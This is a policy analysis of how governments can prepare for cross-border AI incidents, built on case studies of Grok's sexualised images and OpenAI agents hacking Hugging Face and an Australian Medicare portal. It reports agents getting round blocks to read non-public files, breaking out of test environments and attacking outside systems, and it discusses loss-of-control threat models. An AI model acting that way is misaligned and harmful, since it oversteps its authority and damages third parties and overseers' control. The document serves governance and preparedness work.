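# Preparing money, compute and legal powers for a cross-border AI incident at one developer

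## What an AI incident across borders demands, and what can be prepared

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community and may be more than it can handle with its own resources.

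An AI incident can begin at a company in one country and cause damage in others, whose governments may have little information, no legal power over the company and no engineers able to examine the model. In 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, discovered that one of its agents (AI systems that take actions on their own, such as running code) had breached an Australian government statistics portal. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company then waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns that damaging incidents may become a persistent part of life as such agents spread.

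So far, governments have mostly passed laws about reporting AI incidents. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency planning, counts three jurisdictions that require companies to report them (California, New York and the European Union). It finds no US federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. These cover response and recovery as well as reporting, but they are voluntary, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

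Even the reporting duties cover fewer incidents than the OECD definition would. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current capability), sets its threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have passed laws with essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the 2026 cases in which agents broke out of their test environments has clearly met it. An event can therefore be an AI incident under the OECD definition and do real damage abroad without triggering any legal response at home.

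### Home states, host states and the reach of an order

A developer, the servers that run its model, the model's users and the people it harms can all be in different countries. Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and one of its tests is whether countries must coordinate to contain the incident. That test is more useful than counting the countries where victims live, because a model that injures people in only one country still poses a cross-border problem if everyone able to stop it works in another.

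The home state is where the developer is based and from which it controls its models. A host state is any other state where people use the models, where servers run them or where the models cause harm. Bank regulators use the same terms when they plan for the failure of an international bank.

A host state's powers depend on the kind of jurisdiction it is exercising. International lawyers distinguish the authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), to judge disputes under them in court (adjudicative jurisdiction) and to carry out the resulting orders (enforcement jurisdiction). A host state's parliament can require every developer with users in the country to report incidents, and its courts can find a foreign developer in breach and fine it. But its officials cannot enter the developer's offices abroad and switch anything off, because enforcement jurisdiction normally ends at the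 border unless the other state consents. Within its own territory, the host state can still seize a subsidiary's bank account, close a local data centre or tell internet providers to block a service, but these measures give it little control over the model itself.

The home state has the opposite problem. It can reach the engineers and the servers they control, but the people harmed may vote in another country. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements because it can choose to regulate at home.

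### Why it matters that there is one developer

In an AI incident at a single developer, a government can send that company an order to stop, whereas a pandemic has no company to receive one. The developer holds the model weights (the numerical parameters that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model) and the logs of what the model did, and it can turn the model off. A regulator therefore knows years in advance who would receive its order. It can draft the order, find out which employee would carry it out, and test the telephone number for reaching them.

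The same concentration leaves everyone else dependent on the company's own account of events. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A government with the legal power to stop a model therefore also needs a way to learn of an incident without relying on the developer to report it.

Sometimes someone other than the developer is running the model. Fischer and Presta report that an outside lab was conducting the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies in 2026. A regulator's list of addressees should therefore include testing firms and cloud companies.

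Once the weights are public, the list stops being useful. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer has no logs of that use. A shutdown order, meaning a legal order to stop running a model or a data centre, would then reach only the developer's own copy. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, single out open models as hard to monitor for this reason. Theft has a similar effect, though there is one unknown holder instead of thousands. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, warned that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond. The remaining options are to act on the hardware and to defend the likely victims. The developer can still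 help because it knows the model best, but it can no longer end the incident.

### Money, compute and legal authority

Regulators can prepare money, compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run models) and legal authority. A developer might post a bond that it forfeits if it fails to act when its own declared danger signs appear, as Mengesha (2026) proposes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A government laboratory might hold reserved time on a public supercomputer and a standing right to test the developer's system there. California officials have proposed a power to halt a model immediately, before a court reviews the order, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, but the legislature has yet to approve it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

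Pre-positioning means arranging money, equipment, staff or access in advance so that a responder can use them without asking for further permission. A budget that a minister must still release, or a dataset that the company must still agree to share, does not qualify.

A regulator may want to cut off compute to stop a dangerous model from running, or responders may want to use compute to run a copy of the model in isolation, reproduce the failure and check whether a repair works. Cutting compute off requires an order to whoever operates the data centre, and therefore enforcement jurisdiction over the place where the chips are. It also requires knowing where they are, and The Future Society says that no US agency can verify the location of the most powerful AI chips or what is running on them. Using compute requires a contract, money and trained staff, and chips in any friendly country will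 do. But a small host state that can rent all the hardware it needs will have little use for it without the weights or some other form of access, which only the developer can grant while the model remains private.

### The argument for committing in advance

Pre-commitment is a state's or company's binding decision, made before an incident, about who will act, with what resources and on what condition (the trigger). The argument for pre-commitment has three premises: harm grows while the response is delayed, powers that officials improvise in a crisis may turn out to be unlawful, and states bargain badly once they can see who has lost what. If all three are true, governments should settle these matters early, even if doing so has some disadvantages.

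The case against delay is strongest when harm is still spreading. Somani and colleagues warn that when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, containment may not work if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Yet SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York and Illinois laws will shorten the ordinary period to 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. A regulator that starts looking for a legal basis and a budget only when the report arrives adds further delay. Speed helps less once the damage is complete, as after a data theft, though early notice still lets victims protect themselves.

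Readiness costs money even in years without an incident. Mengesha observes that warning systems shrink to periodic check-ins without continuous funding and skilled analysts. Because everyone benefits but only a few pay, each party has reason to leave the job to others. The money may also go toward preparing for the wrong emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

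They propose asking which government capabilities would help in many different incidents, rather than which incident is most likely. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 such capabilities against scenarios ranging from cyberattacks to loss of control. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not field the capability in time without preparing it. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other states ranked near the top under almost every method. Measures to contain a deployed model were seldom needed, but where they were, they could decide the outcome. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two of them rating each capability, and treat the results as tentative. Still, the results suggest that named officials, contact lists and joint exercises are cheap and nearly always useful, whereas containment measures are expensive and will mostly go unused, so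 a government has to justify them as insurance against the worst cases.

Triggers are harder to get right than budgets, because a trigger loses credibility if it fires too easily and lets harm accumulate unseen if it fires too late. Existing laws tend to act too late. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, when the thief has already had the weights for some time. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox obliges a state to notify. Their own procedure includes automatic triggers of that kind, but it still discarded three of the ten incidents on which they tried it, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Since no single threshold will suit every case, a sensible design would attach easy, reversible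 steps, such as preserving logs or opening a line between governments, to a low trigger and reserve shutdown for a high one.

Courts can still strike down emergency powers passed in advance, and loosely drafted powers give officials a standing opportunity for abuse. Many American states have emergency statutes that legislators wrote for floods, fires and enemy attacks but that cover almost any "man-made" disaster. A governor facing an AI emergency would be tempted to stretch one of them. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergency declarations indefinitely.

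The Cato Institute proposes tighter drafting of emergency powers. It wants a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved, a declaration that lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period such as 14 days, a fixed end date, and a list of the tools that officials may use in an AI emergency. Under these conditions, a governor could still act in the first hours. Two of the conditions affect the other preparations. Independent experts need access to the model to make a finding, so access has to be in place before the power that relies on it. The Cato Institute would also bar officials from commandeering private property, so responders could not seize compute during an incident and would have to contract for it in advance.

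Governments can agree to share costs more easily before an incident, while they do not know whose residents will suffer. Afterwards each government can count its own losses, and the home state has reason to shield its company just as host states try to claim the company's local assets. The evidence for this premise about bargaining is thinner than for the other two. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among those who wanted to cooperate. This result gives governments a good reason to tell one another their plans, but it concerns uncertainty before a catastrophe, not disputes over known losses afterwards. Governments are also less uncertain about AI than the premise assumes, because the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China and most other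 governments already know that they will be host states.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that states are deadlocked now and that a crisis may finally make them agree, as the Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. But both are examples of rules for the next disaster, which do little for the people caught in the current one. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that reform after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions and expertise, and they recommend drafting treaty texts now for later use. Procedures may be easier to agree on early. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points to Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders who exercised together for a simulated earthquake and developed a joint operating procedure, without their governments having to settle much else.

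Setting money aside in advance can also weaken a company's reason to avoid damage, if it expects someone else to pay. A public fund for victims would have this effect unless the state could recover the cost from the developer. Requiring the company to provide financial security (insurance, a bond, a guarantee or a deposit) before it may operate gives it more reason to avoid damage, provided the sum is large enough to matter to the company.

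A developer may also take less care if it expects regulators to hesitate before switching off its model. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a simultaneous failure across the major AI providers could bring down services from banking to healthcare. A company whose model runs inside those services can reasonably expect such hesitation. A shutdown order is a credible threat only if someone has worked out before the incident how the hospitals and banks would manage without the model.

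## Grok's sexualised images: many states act against one developer

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok within a day of each other. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's American company xAI, available as a separate app and within his social network, X. In December 2025 xAI had added an image tool to Grok on X. Users found that they could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress the person, and some of the people in the photographs were children. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, of which over 23,000 appeared to depict children.

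In Britain, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if a machine made it. For sexual images of adults, legality depends on consent. Until February 2026, British law punished people who shared such an image without consent or threatened to, but not people who only created one.

### The first six weeks

The earliest firm date for the incident is 25 December 2025, the first day covered by a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. The research group AI Forensics collected the posts, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

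Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and ordered a temporary block of Grok on 11 January, as Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports. The notices invoked section 233 of a 1998 communications act. The regulator objected that the companies relied on users to report images and had not built adequate safeguards, according to MLex's *Malaysian regulator restricts X's Grok AI after safeguards deemed inadequate* (2026). Indonesia had blocked Grok on 10 January. That order was based on a 2020 regulation that makes online providers responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*.

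Britain acted more slowly. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. A week later, it sent X legally binding requests for information.

The European Commission first acted on 8 January, when it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, tportal's *EK traži od X-a da sačuva sve dokumente* reports. On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Act covers X as a platform and is separate from the EU's powers over general-purpose AI models.

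French prosecutors had been investigating X's algorithms since January 2025 and extended the inquiry to Grok's images in January 2026, according to Clubic's *La France hausse le ton face à Elon Musk*. On 3 February, French police searched X's Paris office together with Europol, the EU police agency.

| Jurisdiction | First binding act | Days after 25 December | Direct effect on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
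| Malaysia | Notices, 3 January; block, 11 January | 9; 17 | Unavailable until 23 January |
| European Union | Order to keep documents, 8 January | 14 | None |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | 16 | Unavailable until the company met conditions |
| Britain | Information requests, week of 19 January | 25–31 | None |
| France | Search of X's office, 3 February | 40 | None |
| Netherlands | Court ban with daily penalties, March | 66–96 | Ban on creating the images |

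All of these actions were based on laws that predated the incident. Sostav's *Голландский суд запретил Grok «раздевать» людей без их согласия* reports that an Amsterdam court relied on the EU's data protection regulation, reasoning that processing pictures of real people without their consent violates their privacy.

Other governments had only issued warnings or asked questions by 26 January. Jahangir reports that India's technology ministry threatened X with the loss of its legal protections. X blocked more than 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts, but officials reportedly considered this insufficient. Brazilian agencies gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from producing the images. Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry, and Australia's online safety regulator asked X about its safeguards.

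The attorney general of California, xAI's home state, opened an investigation in January. He also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

### What xAI changed, and for whom

On 8 January xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). By 15 January X had announced a second restriction, on editing images of real people in revealing clothing.

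Accounts differ on how far that second restriction reached. The announcement quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* applies it to "all users, including paid subscribers". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a promise to stop undressing people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Just Security interprets the change the same way and concludes that xAI was doing the legal minimum in each country.

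The restrictions did not fully work. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said that the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

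Britain obtained changes from xAI that its law did not clearly require. In February Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. After talks with Ofcom, xAI nevertheless stopped the app from generating images of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom reported that by October xAI had also barred people with British internet addresses from using the app's image tool for pornography, and had stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

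### Proceedings still open

Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not issued even a provisional decision. It had dropped one part of the case, on keeping children away from pornography, after X fixed its age checks.

The EU investigation was also unresolved in early December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and none mentioned Grok. The EU had imposed the right duty in advance, but X decided which of its services the reports would cover.

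In France, Musk ignored a summons to an interview on 20 April. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, a step that can lead to trial. If Musk or the companies fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant with the same legal effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August a deputy prosecutor was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

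Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, eleven months after the images began to spread. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the states want damages and further safeguards, and that California has announced nothing since January. The company, which now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, replied that child sexual abuse material has no place on X or in Grok, and that people who try to create it should face prosecution.

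### Could anyone have stopped it?

Tests by Reuters support Just Security's claim that nobody effectively stopped Grok. Its claim that nobody could have done so without multilateral coordination is much weaker, because xAI is an American company and an American court can order it to change its product without a treaty or any other country's consent. Just Security itself calls this an easy case, since no country protects child sexual abuse material as free expression. An injunction might still have taken weeks.

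A treaty would also have needed American cooperation, of which there was little. In April the US Justice Department told French authorities that it would not help them investigate X, according to a letter obtained by the Wall Street Journal and reported by Reuters. The letter described the French case as an attempt to regulate a public square in a way contrary to the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US constitution. The case also covers X's algorithms and data handling, so the refusal does not prove that Washington would have resisted a narrower request about images of children. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter.

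The same events can support the opposite view, that separate national pressure worked. xAI had restricted the tool twice within three weeks of 25 December, and no international body had ordered it to. But it is hard to tell from the dates which pressure mattered. The first restriction came two days before any country blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot have caused it, although fear of them might have. It came on the same day as Malaysia's second notice and the EU's order to keep documents, and one day before Ofcom's deadline. The second followed two national blocks, the opening of the British investigation and a Malaysian threat of legal action, all in less than a week and amid worldwide public anger.

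The places where the changes applied are better evidence of their cause than their timing. xAI blocked pornographic images only for people with British internet addresses, most likely because of pressure from British authorities. Public anger about Grok was international, so it can hardly explain a block limited to Britain. The same reasoning applies to the January restriction, if xAI did limit it to countries where the images were illegal.

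National pressure therefore seems to have changed the product in the states that applied it, but it came too late for most of the people in the first wave of images. The Amsterdam case file suggests that Grok may have made millions of sexualised images in the tool's first 11 days. xAI launched the tool in December, so those 11 days had ended by 10 January at the latest, the day Indonesia imposed the first block.

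The faster warnings between governments that Just Security recommends would have done little to reduce this delay, because the images were public on X and regulators already knew about them. Just Security's proposed minimum duty to respond would have helped more, because it would have bound governments that otherwise did nothing. The existing Global Online Safety Regulators Network could not fill this gap. Jahangir describes it as a forum whose members work under different laws and are limited in what information they can share.

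### What gave host states a hold on the company

Network blocking was the only power that took the product away from users within days. A state orders internet providers in its territory to stop connecting customers to a service, so it needs no help from the developer or the developer's home state. Malaysia and Indonesia could do this by administrative order. Ofcom must apply to a court, which may order a block only if it is proportionate and would prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom calls this a high bar and says it is unlikely to seek such orders routinely because they affect freedom of expression. The British procedure protects better against abuse, but it would have been hard to complete before the first wave of images was over.

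A block also gives a state leverage over the company. Malaysian officials met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access two days later, after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC LIFTS TEMPORARY ACCESS RESTRICTION ON GROK* (2026). Indonesia demanded formal registration with the government and changes to moderation before it would restore access. A state has more leverage when the company wants its users more. Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. If he is right, the blocks worked against that aim by cutting off users in whole countries.

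But a block only restricts use of Grok within the country. Someone abroad can still upload a photograph of a Malaysian woman, and the result can circulate on X, which neither order named. xAI can also set different rules for different countries, so it can easily satisfy one government while leaving the tool running elsewhere.

A local office gives investigators a place to search and employees to question. There was one in France, and investigators did not need American permission to search it. The search did not bring Musk to Paris, however, and French officials could not alter Grok from the office.

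Fines were the slowest form of pressure. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6 per cent, but both must first complete their investigations. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) notes that in late January X had still not paid the €120 million fine the Commission imposed in December over its verification badges, though the three-month deadline had not yet passed. The Amsterdam court instead set a penalty for future conduct of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million for each company. This penalty builds up from the first day but reaches its ceiling after 100 days, and a company rich enough to pay it could then continue at no further cost under that order.

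## OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

Regulators could see Grok's images on X, but when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in June and July 2026, only OpenAI and the victims had any evidence of it. No government could respond until OpenAI or a victim noticed. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly within days. The Australian government did not detect the intrusion into its systems and learned of it from OpenAI 84 days later.

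### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during an OpenAI test. According to HRD's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had determined that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack but had not identified the model. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face called its own AI integral to detecting and investigating the breach.

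OpenAI established on 20 July that the agents were its own. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it.

The attack was public for four days before its source was disclosed. During that time, a regulator with a shutdown order ready would not have known where to send it. Because there are few frontier developers, the regulator could still have asked each of them on 16 July whether its systems were the source. A prepared power to demand quick answers would have suited this case, but it would have failed if the attacker had been running a model with public weights.

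The American authorities relied on general powers of investigation. The FBI handles computer intrusions whether or not AI is involved. State attorneys general sent OpenAI subpoenas for evidence and a letter telling it to preserve evidence. California's SB 53 offered no clear basis for action because the attack did not clearly reach the law's threshold of deaths or damage. The National (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to OpenAI's announcement by calling for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation.

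Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

### The Medicare portal, day by day

The Australian incident began on 18 June, when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look up public spending on medicine. The model kept running into blocks and found a way around them into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files there and wrote files to the server, according to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

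OpenAI might not have found its agents' access to the portal without the attack on Hugging Face, which led it to review their past activity. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access. OpenAI then took 30 days to tell Australia. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address the public uses to report security flaws.

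| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers it | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives a technical briefing | 96 |
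| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 98 |

The usual figure of 84 days between the access and the email mixes dates from two time zones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament, puts the access between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, so the delay is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

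The government lost time too. Its cybersecurity staff were supposed to check the inbox daily, but they first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend passed before they began to validate the flaw. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which tests and studies AI models for the government, heard about the incident nine days after the email.

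The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government described the material as aggregate statistics that were not particularly sensitive. Accounts of the agent's other activity differ. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported in September that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, considered the agent's contact with three other government bodies "entirely normal". The later timeline in Information Age describes the agent trying and failing to get non-public medical data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare.

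### What Australia could compel, and what it had to ask for

Australia had no AI law that required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could choose whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

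Criminal law was the other possible source of compulsion. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said on 24 September that he would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but the government has not confirmed this. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

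The difficulty is probably proving what the company knew. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Computer crime laws generally target people who mean to break in, and OpenAI says its models did something the company did not intend.

A police investigation might still have helped obtain evidence. Stone cites a commercial directory that puts OpenAI's Australian workforce at about 75, and those employees would have been subject to Australian law. But if OpenAI keeps its logs in the United States, Australian police would probably have needed American help to seize them, and the US Justice Department had refused such help to France in the case against X five months earlier.

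The government needed nobody's permission to act within its own territory. It closed the portal, moved the data to a better-protected platform and examined its own server, but these steps did not let it reconstruct everything the agent had done. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had no clear understanding of the agent's actions until OpenAI's technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, so the company was not responsible for all of the delay.

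Services Australia investigated with the help of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for electronic intelligence and cyber security. OpenAI searched its own records, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described as petabytes of logs. Stone asked officials how much staff time the Australian work had taken, whether they had hired outside help and what other work had to wait, but nobody could tell him. He argues that taxpayers may in effect be paying for part of OpenAI's research. Without a record of the cost, the government would also struggle to bill OpenAI.

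### Who must tell a foreign victim

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. The Australian email shows that this promise still left OpenAI to decide whom to tell, when and by what route. Altman met Marles in early September, after OpenAI discovered the breach and before it told the government. Marles has said that he does not know what Altman knew at the time. Stone adds that OpenAI's representatives had been arranging announcements with ministers' offices, so the company had better addresses to use.

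OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the parliamentary inquiry into AI, which held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. By then the company had published a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. The company can revise this commitment. Singapore has demanded immediate notice of such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

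Such a duty would have to name the recipient. A report to an agency in California doesn't help an Australian victim unless the agency passes it on. A host state can instead require any developer whose system enters a computer in its territory to tell both the owner and a national contact point. This falls within the state's prescriptive jurisdiction, and a company with local staff and customers has reason to comply. A small organisation with no security team, such as a wiki operator, would depend on the national contact point to explain the notice.

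The threshold for reporting an incident matters as much as who receives the report. Nobody died in the Australian incident, and the portal held no patient records, so a law modelled on SB 53 would not have covered it. A duty to report any unauthorised entry would have covered it, but would also produce many reports about trivial events. If developers must report immediately, their first notice will often be wrong or incomplete because they will still be reading their logs. A sensible law would require a short warning at once and a full account later.

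Australia has moved in this direction but has not yet passed a law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review covered reporting thresholds and pathways, the duties of AI firms during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

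The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) also quotes a recommendation to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. These protections would resemble Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident.

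Protection of this kind may spare a company that deserved a penalty. The argument for it is that a reporting duty starts only when the company knows something, and a developer that expects punishment for whatever it finds has reason not to search its logs. Under another recommendation, however, the government will consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model then causes. That would make ignorance riskier for the developer. The two measures are compatible if the protection covers prompt reporting and the offence covers neglect.

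Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies, including those that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines would work on companies this rich and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. By the start of December, the government still planned to introduce its AI legislation in 2027 and had not said how many hours or days companies would have to report.

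### The proposal for an AI crisis plan

*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published in Open Forum by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors, had proposed a national plan for AI emergencies before the breach was known. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework assigns each type of hazard to a minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but it has no category for AI. Officials would therefore fall back on the arrangements for cyber incidents, which the framework defines as events affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon affects none of these. Grundy and Sadler fear that in such a case the wrong minister would lead the response, with the wrong experts involved.

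Grundy and Sadler want an explicit AI category and a dedicated plan. Under the plan, officials would meet developers, data centre operators and safety experts in advance to agree who may authorise each step, such as restricting access to a model or isolating an affected system. Officials would also work out what happens to essential services that depend on the model, set up lines of communication with the United States, and rehearse. Grundy and Sadler also recommend amending critical infrastructure law so that it clearly covers large AI data centres and gives the government emergency powers over them where relevant.

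The Medicare breach is weak evidence for Grundy and Sadler's main argument. The intruder read non-public files and wrote to a server, which affected confidentiality and integrity. This AI incident was therefore also an ordinary cyber incident, and the cyber agencies were the right ones to handle it. Grundy and Sadler define an AI crisis as a threat to public safety or national security involving a frontier system. The prime minister called the breach minor, so it probably would not have activated their plan.

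Most of the prepared responses would not have helped either. Australia heard from OpenAI almost three months after the agent's visit, so there was no service to pause and no access to restrict. Emergency powers over Australian data centres would not have covered OpenAI's logs, which were in another country.

Their advice about relationships holds up better here, though contact alone was not enough. They warn against companies and crisis officials meeting for the first time during an emergency. OpenAI had plenty of contact with Australian ministers and still wrote to a public inbox. The company and the government lacked an agreed route for bad news, with a named duty officer in the government, a named counterpart in the company, and an understanding of what each would pass on. A crisis plan or a one-page agreement with each developer could set this out. The rest of the plan would matter much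 more in a faster attack, or one on hospitals, than it did here.

### Which preparations would have saved time

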